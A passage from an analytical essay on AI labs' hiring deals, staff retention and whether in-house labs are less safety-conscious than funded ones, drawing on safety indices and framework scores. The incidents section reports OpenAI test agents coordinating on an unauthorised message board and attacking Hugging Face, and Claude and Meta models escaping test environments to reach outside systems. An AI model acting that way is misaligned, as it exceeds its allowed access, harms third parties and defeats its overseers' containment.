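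| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Scale's chief executive and some staff | Muse | Some of the researchers Meta hired that summer left within weeks |

Adept built AI agents, which operate software on a user's behalf. *Amazon Onboards Adept* reported that Amazon hired two thirds of Adept's employees and licensed its models and data. The FTC then asked Amazon informally for details, according to Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). The team released Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser, nine months after the deal. But GeekWire found that one co-founder left after four months and two more, both now at Meta, after about a year. David Luan, who led the team, left in February 2026.

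李 reports in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* that in July 2026 Amazon closed the lab Luan had run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company also stopped developing most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model, which it planned to present that autumn. Pieter Abbeel, who came to Amazon through a similar deal with the robotics start-up Covariant, leads the work. 李 attributes the cuts to limited compute. If that is right, hiring more researchers would not have solved Amazon's problem, and supplying chips to outside labs may have hurt its own teams more than the departures did.

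Google's deal with Character.AI brought back two former employees. Kahn (2026) writes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that one of them, Shazeer, had helped build an early Google chatbot and left in 2021, frustrated that the company would not release it. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer went on to co-lead Gemini. He then left for OpenAI after less than two years. Google kept the licence and had benefited from his work, but it could not stop him from taking his experience to a competitor.

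### Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of Meta's new lab. That figure overstates what Meta paid for him and his colleagues, because it also bought nearly half of a company that the deal valued at about $29 billion. Field (2025) reported in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that Meta then spent billions more on individual researchers.

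Four of Meta's first recruits came from OpenAI: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though he had an obvious interest in portraying anyone who accepted as greedy. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that another recruit, Ethan Knight, quit the core team within weeks, and that Meta described two other recruits who soon left as members of its wider AI organisation.

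Even so, Meta kept enough people to produce new models. In September 2026, about 15 months after the Scale deal, it announced Muse, a family of open models with an assistant. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of the company's best-paid researchers, had delayed leaving until the launch. By then Meta had replaced some of the researchers it had lost. In August it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI earlier that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

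Hiring a safety team went worse. In late June 2026 Meta recruited the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety start-up that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. About three months later it let them go, blaming a clash of working styles (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"*). A Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta said its lab was still working on safety. The episode suggests that hiring careful people isn't enough to make a company careful, although one failed team is not much evidence.

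### Who stays and who leaves

Two firms that analyse public career data have compared the labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured retention, the share of new staff who were still there two years later. Its figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The yearly losses in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming people left at a steady rate. Zeki Data counted how many researchers and engineers joined each lab for every one who left (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

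| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Retention doesn't obviously depend on who owns the lab. One outside lab and one in-house lab each kept about four fifths of these hires, and another of each type kept about two thirds. Meta's figure doesn't show how well its superintelligence lab retains people, since everyone in the sample joined at least two years before that lab existed.

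The last column favours the outside labs more clearly. This is partly because they have grown so fast, and a lab full of recent arrivals will have few departures for a while. Shares in a company that hasn't yet gone public also give researchers a reason to join and stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers wanted equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a public offering, and that Dario Amodei worried about people joining Anthropic for the money. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 may therefore make it easier for its staff to leave.

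In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for every one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic, a funded lab, therefore hired more of them than Meta did, even after Meta's hiring spree. Google owns part of Anthropic, so some of its money may have helped a competitor recruit from DeepMind.

### What the move does to each lab

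When a researcher changes labs, the old lab loses their labour but keeps most of its methods, while the new lab gains both their labour and their know-how. If the new lab was behind, the move should bring it closer to the frontier, even if the leader slows a little.

It is hard to show that losing researchers slows a lab. Axios notes that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay, but we can't tell from this how long they delay a model. Google's case is ambiguous. In June 2026, when Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left within days of each other, Kahn wrote that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five. The models had fallen behind before the two men left, so their departures can't have caused the decline. DeepMind staff told Nolan that frustration over Google's position was one reason people were leaving. Google has since released stronger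 models, though these may partly reflect work by people who have left.

Zeki reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6% of joiners did. This is a change in the mix of staff, and the number of specialists may still have risen. At two arrivals per departure, about 19 specialists would leave among every 100 leavers, while about 31 would arrive among the 200 joiners. The new specialists may be less experienced than those who left.

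Researchers clearly take know-how with them when they move. Luan said on leaving Amazon that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". He was praising his own company, but his co-founders' careers fit the claim. Labs have tried to slow the spread of know-how by publishing less. Nolan recounts that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and that Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. If so, the rules may have led some staff to leave and take with them methods that the rules were meant to keep from competitors.

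Pay has risen even at labs that weren't hiring from a particular rival. OpenAI gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock options vest sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Google also gave some researchers stock on a faster schedule. These costs probably don't slow a leading lab much. Paying 1,000 researchers $1.5 million each would cost about 4% of the $39 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Higher pay is probably a bigger problem for universities and non-profit testers, which compete for some of the same people with much smaller budgets.

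The break-even formula from the debate about Amazon left hiring out, but it is easy to add. Suppose that each dollar spent in-house takes *h* dollars' worth of work away from some third lab, where a dollar adds a risk of *c*. Each dollar for the funded lab takes away *k* dollars' worth in the same way. Funding then lowers risk only if

*d* > (*a* − *kc*) / (*b* − *hc*).

In the earlier example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If *c* is 1, the break-even displacement without hiring is 50%. If only the in-house lab poaches staff, and *h* is 0.5, the break-even rises to 67%, because building now slows another lab down. If the funded lab poaches just as much, it falls to 33%. If only the in-house lab poaches but the newcomers' know-how raises *b* from 2 to 3, it falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that poaching favors building only if the in-house lab takes more from its rivals than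 the funded lab would, and doesn't become much more dangerous by doing so. Zeki's figures for DeepMind give no reason to expect that an in-house lab would take more.

The formula also counts the third lab's lost work as a reduction in risk, which is wrong if the people who leave are the ones who test its models.

Hiring deals did not obviously increase the number of serious competitors. Google and Meta were already competing at or near the frontier, and Inflection, Adept and Character.AI became less ambitious after their leaders left. Microsoft is the main exception, because the people it hired in 2024 later led its attempt to reach the frontier.

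### November 2023, when a funder offered to hire the lab

Four months before the Inflection deal, Microsoft tried to hire a much larger team from OpenAI, the lab it was funding. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late on Sunday, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

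By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return, with a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

An employee who resigns alone usually gives up unvested shares, close colleagues and a large supply of compute. Microsoft could replace all three, which made the employees' threat to leave much more believable. The directors had to choose between taking Altman back and running a lab with almost no staff.

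Microsoft's offer was only one of the reasons the board gave way. Many employees supported Altman, and many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, a sale the crisis put in doubt. They might have revolted without Microsoft's offer, but leaving together would have been harder.

If the staff had moved, OpenAI's work would have continued in-house at Microsoft. The number of frontier labs might not have changed, since OpenAI would have had few people left, but a non-profit board would no longer have controlled the work. The offer depended on Microsoft being both a funder and a potential employer, because an investor without data centres or a licence could not have offered the same thing.

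The crisis prompted the CMA to open an inquiry that December into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. It closed the case in March 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. In its decision on Inflection, however, the CMA had assumed that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy from its first investment in 2019.

### Whether each route leads people to found new labs

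People often describe OpenAI's founding in December 2015 as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. The best evidence from the time is an email that Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, which later came out in their legal dispute. Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's public announcement didn't mention Google, and stressed research that would benefit everyone, without pressure to make a profit. Musk has said that he helped start OpenAI because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously, but he gave that account years later, after falling out with OpenAI.

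The email shows that fear of Google was a motive, but not that buying DeepMind was decisive. Google also had a strong research group of its own, and it might have alarmed Altman and Musk even if it had owned only part of DeepMind.

Anthropic's origin is a weaker case. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, about a year and a half after Microsoft's first investment, and commentators have often linked the two. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or because it opposed selling products, though he said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He said the real disagreement was over how to develop and sell AI responsibly, and whether the people in charge could be trusted to do so. Amodei had a reason to play down any objection to Microsoft's money, since Anthropic had by then accepted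 billions from Amazon and Google. But no document from the time contradicts him as clearly as Altman's email supports the story about Google.

More recently, people have left both kinds of lab to start their own. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024, the year after the crisis, and founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. David Silver left DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop. A former DeepMind engineer told her that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". This is one engineer's complaint about working in-house, and it may not be why Silver or Dean left. Commercial pressure isn't unique to in-house labs, and Shazeer had the opposite complaint in 2021, that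 Google was too slow to release a product.

Many of these new labs struggle to keep their founders. By August 2026, four co-founders of Thinking Machines had left within a year, and Safe Superintelligence had lost its chief executive to Meta. Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought the exits from Thinking Machines had "more to do with money than otherwise". A start-up's stock options are riskier than shares in Google or Meta, which staff can sometimes sell within months.

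When a large company pays billions to bring founders back, leaving to found a start-up becomes more attractive. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, although his start-up never became a leading lab. An investment like Amazon's in Anthropic mostly rewards founders who keep their lab going, while a hiring deal can pay them for giving it up. Hiring deals may therefore lead to more start-ups without adding as many lasting competitors.

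## Are in-house labs less careful than funded ones?

The case for funding an outside lab assumes that a lab the company built itself would care less about risk. Several organisations now rate AI companies on safety, so we can roughly check this assumption. We count Anthropic and OpenAI as funded labs, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX's xAI as in-house labs.

### The AI Safety Index

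The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most detailed grades. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies on this evidence.

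The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. The experts gave each company one letter grade per domain, usually grading only the domains they knew well, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain on the American scale (A = 4, F = 0), then averaged the six domains. Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

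| Domain (indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
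| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |

Both funded labs rank above all three in-house labs, with an average score of 2.47 against 1.33. But Google DeepMind is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI, which is less than one step on the grading scale. It is 1.36 points ahead of xAI, another in-house lab, and that gap is larger than the one between the two groups' averages. The ranking could also be a coincidence, since a random ranking of five labs would put any given pair in the top two places one time in ten.

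Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did badly on existential safety, the domain closest to the dangers in the race models. This domain covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy, and gave them credit mostly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

### What the companies promise

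The index doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, because the institute chose companies mainly by how well their models ranked in April. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) includes both. It was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and scores 12 frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria have different weights, but the four dimensions in the table count equally.

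| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 23% | 7% | 11% | 22% |
| Setting limits on risk | 21% | 28% | 21% | 27% | 13% | 16% | 21% |
| Safeguards | 41% | 38% | 27% | 20% | 28% | 23% | 5% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 18% | 18% | 16% |

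A company deciding whether to fund or build needs to compare its own lab with the one it might fund. Google's framework scores 20%, compared with 34% for Anthropic's. Microsoft's scores 18%, compared with 33% for OpenAI's. Amazon's also scores 18%, well below those of both labs it funds. These comparisons all support the diversion argument.

Much of the gap is in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The funded labs lead by an average of 24 points there, compared with 12 points across the other three dimensions. Ownership might explain part of this. A separate company has to set up its own board and oversight, and has good reason to describe them. An in-house lab may rely on its parent's auditors and risk committees without mentioning them in its framework. But in-house governance may also be weaker in practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell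 which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They criticised OpenAI similarly because its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

A framework is a promise that a company may not keep. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first made the model available in March 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for the same kind of document, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

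Companies can also change their promises. Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to pause alone if the danger becomes too great, and commits it only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Two of the four companies are funded labs and two run in-house labs, so competition seems to explain the changes better than ownership does.

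### What outside tests add

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held up under identical tests in July, while Google's and xAI's did not. This fits the pattern in the ratings but covers only one model per company. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Good results on such tests show that a company protects its products against misuse, but they give little evidence of whether it would delay its next model because of a bad test.

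Outside testing before release is more relevant to a race. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI the most credit for this, but almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay some of their testers. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. A dangerous model could therefore cause harm inside the company before outside testing was complete.

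### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind is the clearest counterexample to the idea that in-house labs are careless. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave it 21%, compared with 17% for OpenAI, 27% for Anthropic, 5% for Meta, and 3% each for Microsoft and xAI. The categories with the largest weights were risk assessment (27% of the total) and preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers (21%). Google DeepMind beat OpenAI on supporting safety research, by 56% to 37%, and on planning, by 26% to 0%, but OpenAI did better on sharing information about risks. Their ranking therefore depends partly on what the rater values.

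Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and that hasn't prevented the lab from having a serious safety programme. DeepMind's founders were already worried about advanced AI and reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, so the lab's caution may come from them and not from Google. Its leaders also can't control everything Google does. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw a gap between the public warnings of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the conduct of Google, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative on policy".

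Microsoft has less of a record, but in September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January, also generally puts human oversight first. Anthropic already uses its document in training, whereas Microsoft plans to use a revised version of its code from 2027. The draft is evidence that an in-house lab can have similar aims to a funded one. We don't yet know whether Microsoft would keep to the code if doing so made MAI models less useful than their rivals.

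### Incidents and resignations in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it omits some of the most serious known failures at the funded labs. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

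Anthropic has also had failures. It reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta, which runs an in-house lab, also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during a test.

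These incidents are evidence that the funded labs do not have their models under control. They are much weaker evidence that in-house labs do better, because a lab reports more incidents if it runs more tests or looks harder for problems. Suppose one lab runs 10 million tests, its models break out once in every million, and its staff notice 80% of the breakouts. It will find about eight. Another lab runs 1 million tests, its models break out three times as often, and its staff notice 20% of the breakouts. It will probably find one or none, so the lab with the less reliable models will look safer.

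Resignations are similarly hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

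Unlike the graders, Coxon and Robinson had seen the labs from the inside, so their criticism deserves some weight. But a lab can have resignations like theirs only if it has safety staff who feel free to speak. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops former staff from criticising the company. The lack of similar resignations at those two companies is therefore not good evidence that they are careful.

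### The White House accord and the call to slow down

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
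- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board.

*‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed the accord, but that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Both funded labs signed, as did the owners of three of the five in-house labs.

The signatures are not good evidence of care, because signing committed the companies to very little. The accord had no penalties or timetable, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the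 auditors publish what they find, their reports could be far more informative than the signatures.

Earlier in September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Axios later listed Hassabis among the supporters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the opposite, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Support for slowing down came from the heads of both funded labs and of two in-house labs, including xAI, which had just received an F. The Future of Life Institute noted that similar statements earlier in the year applied only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped too. The labs in Gan's model would also stop only if their competitors did.

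Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Google's earlier refusal to release Noam Shazeer's chatbot is another example. These cases involve one funded lab and one in-house lab, and neither decision was mainly about catastrophic risk.

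### Why ownership could matter

An in-house lab can wait longer to release a model if its parent company has other profitable businesses. Google can pay for Gemini from its advertising revenue, so DeepMind doesn't need to impress new investors with each model. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on repeated rounds of outside capital, and investors may be less willing to fund a lab that has fallen behind. But a parent company may also hurry its lab if AI threatens its other businesses, as ChatGPT threatened Google's search engine.

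Reputation also has mixed effects. A scandal over an AI model could damage a large company's other products, which should make the company cautious. But a large company can survive a scandal that would ruin a smaller one. The Future of Life Institute mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. That is less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024. Anthropic, by contrast, sells little besides AI, mostly to businesses that need to trust it.

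In theory, legal liability gives in-house labs a stronger reason to be careful. If Amazon's own lab caused an enormous accident, victims could try to recover the damages from the whole company. If Anthropic caused it, Amazon would normally lose no more than its investment, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts. A funder therefore has less reason to worry about accidents that would cost more than the funded lab is worth. This difference matters less for a catastrophe so large that no court award could compensate the victims.

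Product pressure probably makes in-house labs less careful. A parent company can set release dates and put a new model into products that billions of people already use. The lab's leaders may have no independent board to support a delay. Funded labs face commercial pressure too, but their funders usually can't order a release.

### Why the ratings can't isolate the effect of ownership

OpenAI's and Anthropic's high framework scores may reflect their shared origins more than their funding. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both labs began with a stated mission to make advanced AI safe, so they are not two independent examples of a funded lab. A random ranking of seven companies would put any given pair in the top two places only one time in 21, which would make the scores fairly convincing if we knew nothing else about the companies.

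Other outside labs funded by large technology companies score much worse. Microsoft invested a small amount in the French lab Mistral in 2024, and Mistral came last in the *AI Safety Index* with 0.33 points. Nvidia invested in the Canadian company Cohere, whose framework scored 8%, the lowest of the 12. Neither company is at the frontier, so they aren't ideal comparisons, but they suggest that taking a funder's money doesn't make a lab careful and that the funder's choice of lab matters a great deal.

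Disclosure is another problem, because a lab that tests thoroughly but publishes little will look careless. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Leaving out the information-sharing domain and averaging the other five letter grades doesn't change the order, with Anthropic at about 2.4, OpenAI at 2.0, Google DeepMind at 1.8, Meta at 1.0 and xAI at 0.3. This removes only part of the problem, because the other domains also rely heavily on what companies publish or report about themselves.

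Comparing the same lab under different owners would help, and xAI is the closest example. SpaceX took it over in February 2026, between two editions of the index. xAI's grade fell from D to F, and for the first time it didn't answer the survey. But the grades of OpenAI and two Chinese companies also fell between those editions. Musk ran xAI both before and after the takeover, and the lab had already scored poorly on other ratings as a start-up.

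Google can compare Anthropic and Google DeepMind directly, so it can decide between them without knowing how ownership affects a lab. The comparison is less certain for Microsoft and Amazon, because their present scores describe labs that were still well behind the leaders. A lab may test and publish more as its models become more dangerous, or cut back as it gets close enough to win. A company with no frontier lab would have to guess how careful its future lab would be, and who it hired to run the lab might matter more than who owned it.
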